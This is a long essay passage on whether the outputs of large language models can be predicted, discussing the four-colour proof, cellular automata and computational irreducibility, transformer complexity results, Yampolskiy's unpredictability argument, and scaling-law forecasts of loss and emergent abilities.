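Appel and Haken were also surprised by a program they had written. From 1972 they used a computer to search for a suitable list of arrangements, and they kept adding ideas to the program. When they checked the early versions' analyses by hand, they could always predict how the analyses would go. By 1975 the program, which they compared to a chess-playing machine, was combining the tricks they had given it in ways that were often cleverer than anything they would have tried. They had written all of its rules, so a program can surprise its programmers even without parameters set by training. They later abandoned the program because every improvement had begun to require a major revision, and they did the final version of the search by hand.

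Some later proofs are much larger. Scientific American's *Okay, Maybe Proofs Aren't Dying After All* mentions a 200-terabyte solution, from 2016, to a problem about Pythagorean triples (whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c²). A person reading 20 characters a second would need about 300,000 years to finish it.

### Long computations with predictable results

A computation can be extremely long and still have a predictable result. Adding up the first billion whole numbers would take a person about 32 years at one addition a second, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum in three operations.

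Sometimes people can predict one feature of a result but not the rest. A computer needs about 30 billion comparisons to put a list of a billion names in alphabetical order, which would take a person about 950 years at one comparison a second. Anyone can predict that the finished list will be in order, but predicting which name will come 400th is harder. A person can find where one particular name will end up without sorting the list, by counting the names that come before it in the alphabet, which takes a billion comparisons instead of 30 billion.

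The four-colour theorem makes some other long computations partly predictable. Suppose a program looks for a four-colouring of a map with 100 countries by trying every possibility. There are about 1.6 × 10^60 ways to give each country one of four colours. Anyone who knows the theorem can predict that the program will succeed if it runs for long enough, but not which colouring it will find first.

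People can also make statistical predictions about a long computation without a proof. Heinrich Heesch, who had worked on the four-colour problem since 1936, noticed three easily spotted features never found in an arrangement known to be reducible. A full test for reducibility could be very slow, and an earlier program had taken 26 hours on one difficult arrangement with a ring of 14 countries. Appel and Haken therefore looked for arrangements with none of these features, since such arrangements were very likely to pass the test. They knew that some would fail, but this method let them estimate in advance how much computer time the proof would need.

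A computation can be long and still be predictable. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that a theory of how a large neural network works would be a list of billions of connection weights, so complex that the only way to use it to predict what the network will do with a given input is, in effect, to run the network. But this does not follow from the length of the list. If all the weights were 0, the list would be just as long, but the network would give the same output for every input. Worden describes the list as unstructured, so he would probably reply that the weights of a trained network have no such pattern. This may be true, but he would need to show it separately. Learning algorithms adjust weights to fit patterns in the data, so it would be surprising if the weights had no structure at all.

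One of Worden's own examples shows how little the number of steps matters to whether a person can predict a program's answers. He imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answer in an enormous table. Each run takes only one look-up, but nobody knows where the table came from, so a person who cannot see it has no way to be sure the next answer will be right, even after the program passes 120 tests. If that person learns that somebody filled in the table by ordinary multiplication and checked it, they can predict any entry with a pencil because they now know the rule behind it, even though the table is as large as before.

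Humphreys accepts something similar about simulations. Other philosophers had suggested that mathematicians might one day find exact solutions to equations that scientists can currently solve only by lengthy computation. Humphreys replies that such a discovery would remove the opacity of the relation between the model and its application. This fits awkwardly with his claim that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque. The discovery would not change human nature, so what had seemed impossible for people would turn out to have been impossible only with the methods they knew.

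The same caution applies to the four-colour theorem. Appel and Haken said they did not know whether it had a short proof. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes it as one of the most famous solved problems that mathematicians keep revisiting, sometimes in the hope of a one-page proof. If nobody has found a short proof, there may be none, or nobody may have tried the right approach.

Premise 3 therefore needs premise 4. The model performs 82 billion operations to produce a token, but predicting the token takes that many only if there is no easier way to find out what it will be.

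### What people can do with help

Premise 3 is about "a person", but programmers can work together. If a million people shared the arithmetic for one token of Mistral Large 3, each would have 82,000 operations to do, which would take less than a day at one operation per second without a break. At the same rate, everyone alive could do it together in about ten seconds.

This would not work in practice. Many of the operations need the results of earlier ones, so people would spend most of their time waiting for each other. They would also make mistakes. At a rate of one per million operations, each token would involve 82,000 of them, and a rounding error in the last digit can change which word a model picks. But these are problems of organization and accuracy, and the number of steps does not make it logically impossible for people to work out a token by hand.

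Humphreys thinks the limits that matter are practical. He says that, for most simulations, "no human or group of humans" can in practice reproduce or understand the computation, and he dismisses as fantasy the idea that people could, in principle, work out everything in a simulation without computers. His example is a weather model that takes a million years to run, which would be useless for forecasting because it would finish too late. Wiener's argument from speed relied on a similar deadline.

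How much of a computation people can follow in practice depends on how many of them study it and for how long. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. This fits these practical limits better than a definition that counts a computation as opaque unless a person knows everything relevant about it. A thousand engineers with ten years to study a model can learn far more about it than one engineer can in an afternoon, even if they never get through all the steps.

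Whether "human capacity" includes computers matters more than whether it includes teams. If it includes what people can do with computers, premise 3 is false of every model anyone has run, because a computer carried out all the steps. If it excludes computers, premise 3 is true of large models but shows much less about what programmers can predict. Astronomers can predict eclipses using computers, even if the arithmetic would take too long by hand.

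A computer can predict the time of an eclipse years ahead because the calculation takes far less time than the Moon takes to get into position. But a trained model's output is itself the result of a calculation, so a computer that predicts it by repeating the same arithmetic has no such head start.

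## Whether predicting a result takes as much computation as producing it

A computer with a shortcut could predict the model's result before the model produces it, but premise 4 is that no shortcut exists. That premise is hard to test on a large network, so it helps to begin with programs whose rules fit on one line. Some of these programs have shortcuts that anyone can use by hand, but nobody has found a shortcut for others that look just as simple.

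### Two rules for colouring cells

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change colour together, step by step, according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind the cells form a single row and each is black or white. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight ways to colour three cells, so a rule is just a list of eight results. If 1 stands for black and 0 for white, the eight results form a binary number, which gives the rule its name, as Zwirn (2023) explains in *Explaining Emergence*. There are 256 of these rules, and two of them are:

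| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next colour under Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Next colour under Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from a single black cell, they produce these rows:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 000010000 |
| 1 | 000101000 | 000111000 |
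| 2 | 001000100 | 001100100 |
| 3 | 010101010 | 011011110 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. Each number in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two numbers above it, so it is odd if exactly one of them is odd. Colouring the odd numbers black and the even numbers white therefore gives the Rule 90 pattern. Step 4, for example, corresponds to the row 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, where only the two ends are odd.

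The numbers in Pascal's triangle are the binomial coefficients, so there is a formula for any cell. The cell x places to the right of the centre at step n is black if the binomial coefficient C(n, k) is odd, where k = (n + x)/2. If n + x is odd, the cell is white. A theorem by Édouard Lucas makes this easy to check. It states that if n and k are each written as a sum of different powers of 2, C(n, k) is odd exactly when every power in the sum for k is also in the sum for n.

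For the cell 49,600 places to the right of the centre at step 1,000,000, k is 524,800, which is 524,288 + 512. One million is 524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072 + 65,536 + 16,384 + 512 + 64. Both parts of k are in this list, so the cell is black. For the cell two places further right, k is 524,801, which also includes a 1. The list has no 1, so that cell is white. Running the automaton for a million steps instead would mean computing about a trillion cells.

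### The centre column of Rule 30

Under Rule 30, the middle cell is black, black, white, black and black in the first five rows, and the column continues with no obvious pattern. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about this column. The first is whether it ever starts repeating, and the second is whether black and white occur equally often in the long run. The third, a version of premise 4, is whether finding the nth cell always takes work that grows at least in proportion to n.

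Running the rule for n steps takes about n² cell updates. Wolfram is sure that somebody could improve on n² somewhat, because only a small share of all possible patches of cells can occur in the pattern, but he strongly suspects that nobody can get below n. He has looked for a shortcut using statistical tests and by trying to train a neural network, and has found none.

Rule 30 and Rule 150 differ by only one term. If the three cells are p, q and r, Rule 30 gives the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by 2. Rule 150 omits the product qr, and it has a complete algebraic theory. Under Rule 150, the cell next to the centre is black if the row number, counted from 1 and written in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros.

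In 1986 Erica Jen proved that no two columns of Rule 30 can both end up repeating. Wolfram explains that a cell's colour, its right neighbour's colour and the cell's next colour determine the colour of its left neighbour, so two adjacent columns determine everything to their left. If both repeated, every column to their left would repeat with the same period. But a column far enough to the left stays white for longer than that period and then turns black, which a column with that period cannot do. The argument needs two columns, and nobody has found a version that works for one. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out a centre column that stays one colour forever, but leaves open whether the column can settle into some other repeating pattern.

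There are also shortcuts for parts of the Rule 30 pattern. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, studies the diagonals formed by cells at a fixed distance from the pattern's edge. For example, the cell seven places in from the right-hand edge repeats every 32 steps, so at step 1,000,005 it has the same colour as at step 5, which is black. This does not help with the centre column, because the centre cell is n places from the edge at step n and so lies on a new diagonal at every step. Nersissian proves that the periods of these diagonals grow without limit, and also points out that a formula can take little computation to use but a lot to find.

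### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no method significantly reduces the work needed to determine its behaviour. Pioneer Works' *Picture This* contrasts Rule 30 with an idealized planet, for which a formula immediately gives the outcome of a million orbits. Wolfram conjectured in the 1980s that most systems have no such shortcut.

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, tried to define this idea exactly. It would be too strict to call a process irreducible only if its nth state cannot be reached without going through all the earlier states. A program could compute every row of Rule 30 with black and white swapped, then swap the colors back in the last row. It would never produce the true earlier rows, but it would not be a shortcut.

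Their definition of an irreducible process starts with an enumerator, a machine that writes down states 1, 2, 3 and so on in order until it reaches state n. The fastest enumerator takes time T(n), so its average time per state is T(n)/n. A machine approximates an enumerator if it writes down intermediate results, in order, from which a second machine can recover each true state in a time negligible compared with that average. A process is irreducible if every machine that can compute its nth state, for every n, approximates an enumerator.

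Zwirn and Delahaye then prove that no machine can compute the states of an irreducible process substantially faster than the fastest enumerator. Because the process is irreducible, any machine that computes its states writes down intermediate results that lead quickly to the true states. The second machine recovers all n states from these results in a total time that is negligible compared with T(n). Together the two machines form an enumerator, so they cannot be faster than the fastest one. Since the second machine adds almost no time, the first cannot be substantially faster either.

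This proves what follows if a process is irreducible, but not that any particular process is. Zwirn and Delahaye list Rule 30 and Rule 110 only as candidates, and leave open the problem of proving that any explicit example meets the definition. Twelve years later, Zwirn still listed Rule 110's irreducibility as unproved, although Matthew Cook had shown that the rule can carry out any computation from a suitable starting row.

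Proving that no shortcut exists is difficult because the proof has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Wolfram says that almost all the known results are weak, such as that finding the nth cell takes at least as long as reading the digits of n. The time hierarchy theorem, a general result in computer science, guarantees that some problems have no quick solution. Zwirn and Delahaye explain that it implies, for example, that a computer can solve some problems in about n² log² n steps but not in n². The theorem does not establish whether Rule 30 is one of them.

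The evidence that Rule 30 is irreducible is therefore mainly that people have looked for a shortcut and failed. This carries some weight, but similar evidence has been misleading before. Until the 1990s people assumed that nobody could compute a digit of pi without computing all the earlier ones, but in 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way. His method still takes at least n steps to find the nth digit, so it skips the earlier digits without being much faster. Wolfram also describes a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays the same for at least a million.

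Zwirn and Delahaye suggested computing 2^n in decimal digits as a candidate for an irreducible process, but this candidate looks doubtful. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, points out that a machine can compute powers of 3 without computing all the smaller ones, because 3^(2n) is 3^n × 3^n. The same method works for powers of 2. He also reports that Reisinger and colleagues took a game with a known shortcut and rewrote its rules in an equivalent form that appeared to have none, so a process may look irreducible only because of how someone has described it.

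Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, prefer to read irreducibility as a claim about knowledge, that nobody knows a shortcut in the general case. They tried to predict the results of very small computer programs from results they already had, which would be faster than running the programs. If a program returned 3, 6, 9 and 12, failed to finish in 1,000 steps on the next input, and then returned 18 and 21, their predictor filled the gap with 15. Such guesses can save a great deal of work, but checking one requires running the program for longer or analysing its rule.

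On this reading, premise 4 is easier to defend, because programmers who know no shortcut cannot use one, whether or not one exists. But the premise would stop being true if they learned one.

### How serial a language model's computation is

Most language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that passes its input through a series of layers. The computer can process all the tokens of a prompt at the same time within a layer, but it needs the results of one layer before it can start the next. The number of layers is the same however long the text is.

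Generating text is different because each token depends on the ones before it, so a model needs 500 passes, one after another, to generate 500 tokens. Similarly, a computer with enough processors could update a whole row of Rule 30 cells at once, but it would have to finish each row before starting the next.

Doing work in parallel saves time without reducing the amount of work. One person adding up 1,024 numbers has to do 1,023 additions. If 512 people add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, they finish in ten rounds but still do 1,023 additions between them. Premise 4 is about the amount of work, while Wiener's worry was about speed, which depends on the number of rounds.

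In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal assume that the number of digits a transformer keeps in its arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the length of the text. They prove that simple circuits can then compute everything the transformer computes in one pass, using a number of layers that does not grow with the text. The computation in one pass therefore never requires a chain of dependent steps that gets longer as the text does.

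They add that, under a standard assumption, no transformer can solve certain problems in a single pass for inputs of every length. One example is determining whether a system of linear equations has a solution. The assumption, written L ≠ P, is that some problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time require more than a very small amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. The result about circuits does not depend on the assumption.

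Transformers can solve a much wider range of problems if they write intermediate tokens before answering. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that if the number of intermediate tokens can grow as a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) similarly shows that a transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can compute any function that a circuit with T logic gates can compute.

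Running Rule 30 for n steps takes polynomial time, so a transformer with suitable parameters could take an input of n tokens, compute the rows of Rule 30, and then output the colour of the centre cell. A shortcut for predicting all of that transformer's answers would also be a shortcut for computing that cell's colour in Rule 30.

The time hierarchy theorem gives a stronger conclusion, with no unproved assumption. It shows that some yes-or-no problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in n². With suitable parameters, a transformer could solve such a problem by writing about n³ tokens, and no method could predict all its answers in n² steps. Premise 4 is therefore provably close to true of some possible transformers.

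This doesn't establish premise 4 for the models that companies train. The theorem concerns parameters chosen to solve a particular hard problem, and it holds even if most answers are easy to predict, as long as some are hard. It also concerns inputs of unlimited length, whereas a real model accepts only a limited amount of text. Zwirn and Delahaye note that for any single fixed result, the fastest program just prints it. Someone would still have to find the result before writing that program.

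Speculative decoding provides direct evidence that many of a large model's tokens can be predicted with less computation. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2023) describes this method, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. The large model can do this because it can process tokens in parallel when it already has them. The program keeps the guesses that come before the first one the large model rejects. In the paper's tests, this produced text two to three times faster without changing the large model's outputs. The method saves time only because the small model can often guess what the large one would write.

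In speculative decoding, the large model still has to check every guess, so the method is not a shortcut to predicting a whole answer. One wrong guess can change everything that follows, as the choice between "Queens" and "New" did in the Thinking Machines Lab experiment. But the method does show that some tokens take less computation to predict than others. Even a tiny model can guess the word after "the United States of".

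### Worden's claim about neural networks

Worden claims that one can predict a large network's behaviour only by running it, which amounts to saying that the network is computationally irreducible. Worden says that even a superintelligence could not predict the behaviour any other way.

Cellular automata give another reason to doubt that a neural network's long list of connection weights proves that predicting its output takes as much computation as producing it. A list of eight results fully specifies Rule 30, yet nobody knows a shortcut for computing its centre column. Rule 90 has a list of the same length, and its shortcut takes a few lines of arithmetic. If nobody has proved that Rule 30 has no shortcut, counting a neural network's weights cannot prove that the network has none.

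Worden also argues that nobody can prove anything about a whole range of inputs, because an arbitrarily small change in the input might completely change the output. Some networks are very sensitive to some inputs, but sensitivity near a boundary does not prevent proofs about inputs far away from it. The AND perceptron's output flips at a boundary, where the smallest change can turn a 0 into a 1, yet it provably never outputs 1 when x1 is 0.5 or less. Such proofs may be much harder for large networks, but Worden's argument does not show that they are impossible.

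His claim is more convincing as a description of current practice. To find out exactly what a large model will write in reply to a new and difficult prompt, developers have no better general method than running it. That is a good reason to accept premise 4 for now, if it means only that nobody knows a shortcut for predicting whole answers.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has an argument that does not mention the number of steps at all. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any person, even if they know its goals. The proof is short:

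1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The first line has to mean that the person can predict every decision, because otherwise the third line would not follow. Someone can make a few of the same decisions as a genius without being one. The proof can therefore show at most that some decisions are unpredictable. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still be better than chance. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster cannot predict every move, but if a pawn attacks the grandmaster's queen, the beginner can be fairly sure that the queen will move.

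The second line of argument is reasonable if the prediction is made in time, because someone who knows which move a chess program would make can make that move.

The third line of argument is the weakest. Suppose a person who barely knows the rules of chess has a copy of a strong chess program. They enter each position into the copy and announce its answer as their prediction. If the program uses no random numbers and the copy does the same calculation, every prediction will be right, and the person can win games by playing the predicted moves. But they have not become a strong chess player. The ability to predict comes from the person and the copy together, and the definition of superintelligence does not require a person with a copy of a superintelligence to be less capable than the superintelligence itself.

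Time creates another problem for the third line. A person with pencil, paper and a few million years could work out a language model's answer without understanding it. Most people would not call that person as smart as a system that reaches the same answer in a few seconds.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* tries to improve on the proof. It argues that acting intelligently in a complex environment requires a good model of that environment, so a more intelligent agent has a better model. To predict this agent, a less intelligent one would have to reproduce the better model's results using its own worse model, which the essay considers a contradiction. It is conceivable that the less intelligent agent could make up for this by being faster or simpler, but the essay considers this implausible in practice, because more intelligent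 systems will usually have come under more pressure to be fast and simple too, and artificial networks are already much faster than people.

With that concession, the argument no longer proves that prediction is impossible. It also treats a model of the world and a model of the agent as the same thing. Someone who knows nothing about medicine can predict that a good doctor will order an X-ray for a suspected broken arm, because they have seen doctors do so before. The essay's weaker claim, that prediction tends to get harder as systems become more capable, may still well be right when a system can use facts and methods unfamiliar to the people watching it.

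*Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) describes a better proof, by the physicist Seth Lloyd, that no general method can predict every program's yes-or-no decision before the program makes it. If such a method existed, somebody could write a program that uses the method to predict its own decision and then does the opposite. The prediction would be wrong, so no such method exists. Lloyd concludes that any general method must sometimes take longer to predict a decision than the program takes to make it. The argument is similar to Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

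This result is sound, and unlike Yampolskiy's it does not depend on what "smart" means. But it applies only to methods that must work for every possible program. According to Krumm and Müller, Lloyd allows that a method might predict some deciders all of the time, and all deciders some of the time. Programmers who want to predict one particular model need a method that works for that model, and the model is unlikely to contain a copy of their method and do the opposite of what the method predicts.

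### Predicting the win but not the moves

Yampolskiy uses "Vinge's principle" to mean that a less intelligent agent cannot accurately predict all the decisions of a more intelligent one. The idea comes from Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found he could not write convincingly about minds greater than his own. It implies that whoever designs a system more capable than themselves has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the system will do.

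Even if the principle holds, people can still predict some things about such a system. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which moves it would make. If they had, they could have played as well as it did. But they knew it would try to win. Yampolskiy quotes the website Arbital, which calls this "Vingean uncertainty". As a program gets better, people become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome.

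A famous example is move 37 in the second game of a five-game Go match in March 2016 between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo played on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever have played at that stage. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo had calculated that a human player would choose it about once in ten thousand times. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

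Before the match, however, many professionals expected Lee to win, and so did Lee. Knowing that a system is trying to win is not enough to predict that it will. People could predict AlphaGo's victories with confidence only once they had good evidence of its strength, and even then the prediction was statistical, as Lee's win in the fourth game showed.

In games, it is also easy to ignore the moves, because a win counts the same with or without move 37 and a strange move harms nobody. With a self-driving car, how it reaches the right address matters too. A passenger who could predict that the car would arrive, but not whether it would drive through a park on the way, would have reason to worry. Yampolskiy similarly says that most ways of reaching a desirable result are themselves undesirable or unsafe.

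### Whether running a copy counts as prediction

A chess player with a copy of a chess program can, by running it, state every move before the original makes it. Whether this counts as a prediction depends on what the prediction is for.

Krumm and Müller discuss the question with a thought experiment about free will. John is a cook who chooses his breakfast according to his mood. One morning he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Scientists scanned his flat the evening before and locked a computer in a safe, where it simulates John and everything around him. If the simulation finishes before breakfast, they can tell him what he is about to make. Otherwise, they can open the safe afterwards and show him that the computer reached the same result without any information from that morning.

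They argue that when the simulation finishes doesn't affect whether John's choice was free. They think it matters more whether the computer had to simulate his memories of his wife to get the right answer. If it did, those memories were the source of the choice, and the safe contained another version of John. If the computer could reach the answer by completely different means, John might have reason to worry. They call a process the source of its outputs if reproducing those outputs typically requires simulating the process almost step by step, however long that takes. They conjecture that many processes have this property but have not proved it.

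On this view, a copy does not give an independent prediction, because it repeats whatever the original does. A copy alone also does little to help scientists understand a system, since they may learn the output without learning why it occurred.

A developer who only wants to stop an irreducible system's bad output before it reaches anybody can run a copy that does just as much work as the original, as long as the copy finishes first. The developer can start the copy earlier or run it on a faster computer. Zenil and colleagues note that irreducibility does not rule this out, since it concerns the number of steps and not how long each one takes. A company can also wait for the copy to finish before it lets the original act.

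A copy needs the right input, which Wiener's driver could not have supplied in advance. The forecast can also change the input. If developers tell the original system what the copy did, it receives information that the copy did not have and may act differently.

### Coarse descriptions

Running a copy gives every detail of an output, which is often more than anyone needs. In *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked whether predicting less detailed facts about cellular automata takes less work. According to Zenil and colleagues, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for ways to replace a group of cells with a single larger cell, and for a rule for these larger cells that keeps giving correct results without using the details inside each group.

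Rule 90 gives a simple example of the method. A cell is black if exactly one of the cells two places to its left and right was black two steps earlier. Keeping only every second cell and every second step therefore gives Rule 90 again. In the table above, steps 0, 2 and 4 have black cells at distances 0, 2 and 4 from the centre. Halving these distances gives 0, 1 and 2, as in steps 0, 1 and 2. The smaller automaton omits half of the cells and correctly predicts the rest.

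The method also worked for some automata that appear to be irreducible, which is more surprising because Rule 90 already has a shortcut. A simpler rule correctly predicts these automata's larger-scale behavior, even though their small details may be impossible to predict without running them. Similarly, people can predict how warm a cup of tea will be in ten minutes without following any of its molecules. If this is possible for an automaton, conclusion 5 can be true of a system's exact outputs even though people can predict the features they care about.

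The method does not always work. Zwirn says that Rule 30 seems impossible to simplify this way, and Zenil and colleagues say that large-scale prediction often gets at most a few steps ahead of it. They add that success with some starting rows does not guarantee success with all. The features a simpler rule can predict also may not be the ones people care about.

Even Rule 30 allows good statistical predictions. Wolfram reports that in the first billion steps its centre column has 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones. A prediction of half a billion each would have been off by 0.0025 per cent of the total. But nobody has proved that the proportions will stay close to equal, so the second of Wolfram's prize questions about Rule 30 is still open. Predicting the next billion cells in this way means assuming that they will have similar proportions to the first billion.

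## What developers have and have not been able to forecast

Developers of language models know of no way to predict the text of a particular answer without running the model. They can, however, measure small models, early tests or past behaviour and extrapolate from the results, as one might from the first billion cells of Rule 30's centre column. How well this works depends heavily on what they are trying to predict.

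### Loss

The easiest thing to forecast about a language model is its loss, the number that training is designed to reduce. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The average over a long text measures how well the model predicts that text.

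OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast this average for GPT-4, a language model it released in March 2023. Its developers first trained much smaller models by the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. They then fitted the curve L = aC^b + c to the results, where L is the loss, C is the computation used in training, and a, b and c are constants. The constant c is the loss that would remain no matter how much computation they used, because nobody can predict every word of a text.

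Suppose three small models have losses of 4.2, 2.6 and 1.8, and each used 100 times as much computation as the one before. The loss fell by 1.6 and then by 0.8, so the second drop was half the first. A model with 10,000 times the computation of the third would be two more 100-fold increases away. The next two drops should be 0.4 and 0.2, so the forecast loss is 1.2.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results. It tested the forecast on a collection of its own code that was not in the training data, and the actual loss was very close to the forecast. This is good evidence that developers can predict one result of a very large computation from much smaller ones. But OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or how much computation it used, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

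A forecast loss of 1.2 does not show what the model will be able to do, so OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of problems solved by writing short Python programs. The developers left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on smaller models' results. For each group they predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that produce a working program. They registered these predictions before training finished.

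The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where a forecast based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation was very accurate. OpenAI says the other five forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored lower than expected on the easiest problems. The method works only if smaller models solve a problem at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. It therefore cannot predict when a model will first solve problems that no smaller model can solve.

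Extrapolation can also get the direction of change wrong. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, OpenAI's earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Sudden abilities

The idea that larger models acquire some abilities suddenly had become popular the year before. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) accept that loss follows a predictable curve as computation increases, which researchers have traced over more than seven orders of magnitude. But they argue that nobody can predict "emergent" abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack, just by extrapolating the smaller models' performance.

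Arithmetic is one example. The smaller versions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, got almost no three-digit additions and subtractions right, but the score jumped for the version with 13 billion parameters. Four- and five-digit sums required the largest version, which had 175 billion.

Even that version did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training objective was to blame, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without that change, using about eight times more training computation than GPT-3. The developers' suspicion was therefore reasonable but wrong, even though they had full access to the model.

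In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of this suddenness comes from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model has the same chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. If p is that chance, the chance of getting the whole answer right is p⁵, while the average number of wrong digits is 5(1 − p):

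| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The last column falls by the same amount from each row to the next, but the middle column stays close to zero and then rises sharply. A researcher who looked only at whole answers would think that the first two models could hardly add and that the fourth had suddenly learned how.

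Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models got whole answers right more often than chance. Earlier tests had been too short to detect such low success rates.

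They then looked at claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. Two scoring methods accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed cases. One gives credit only if the output matches the right answer exactly, and the other only if the model's most probable choice is right. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models had seemed to improve suddenly under the second method, the jumps disappeared when the researchers instead scored the probability the models gave to the right choice.

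This explains the arithmetic results convincingly. It also offers a way to forecast them, since someone who knows that p is rising steadily can calculate roughly when p⁵ will start to rise sharply. Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but the formula still matches the pattern in their data.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss on the right answers improved while the ordinary scores stayed near chance, but they add that this did not let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise. Learning that a model gets four digits out of five right is also of little help to a user who needs the correct sum.

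Later work suggests that some jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, to test models at intermediate stages of training. Performance began to improve only when the training loss fell below a certain threshold. This was also true under the two continuous measures the researchers tried, one of which Schaeffer and his co-authors had used.

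Whether a model acquires an ability may also depend on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained on addition using different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. The results fall into two clusters instead of spreading around an average, even when the measure of error is continuous. If two training runs can differ this much because of the seed, a developer can at best forecast the probability that the next run will succeed.

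### Benchmark scores

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) have since tested how often task performance follows a trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, they re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project that had reported reliable trends. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, met this test. On the other 28, performance got worse as loss fell, went up and down, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

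The researchers also found that small changes in the set-up could reverse a conclusion. C4 and RedPajama are two collections of text that developers use to train models. On a question-answering test called CoQA, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text. When they measured loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to improve sooner. Results on another test, CommonsenseQA, showed a clean trend in one project and an irregular one in another, although both projects had trained models on C4. One of the differences between the projects was the number of possible answers to each question.

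A few months later, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They predict accuracy directly from the amount of training computation, without first predicting the loss. Their formula is −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy, C is computation, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For example, an accuracy of 50 per cent gives −log Q = 0.69. If ten times the computation halves this to 0.35, accuracy rises to 71 per cent. Another tenfold increase raises it to 84 per cent. On multiple-choice tests, they first adjust the scores so that random guessing scores zero.

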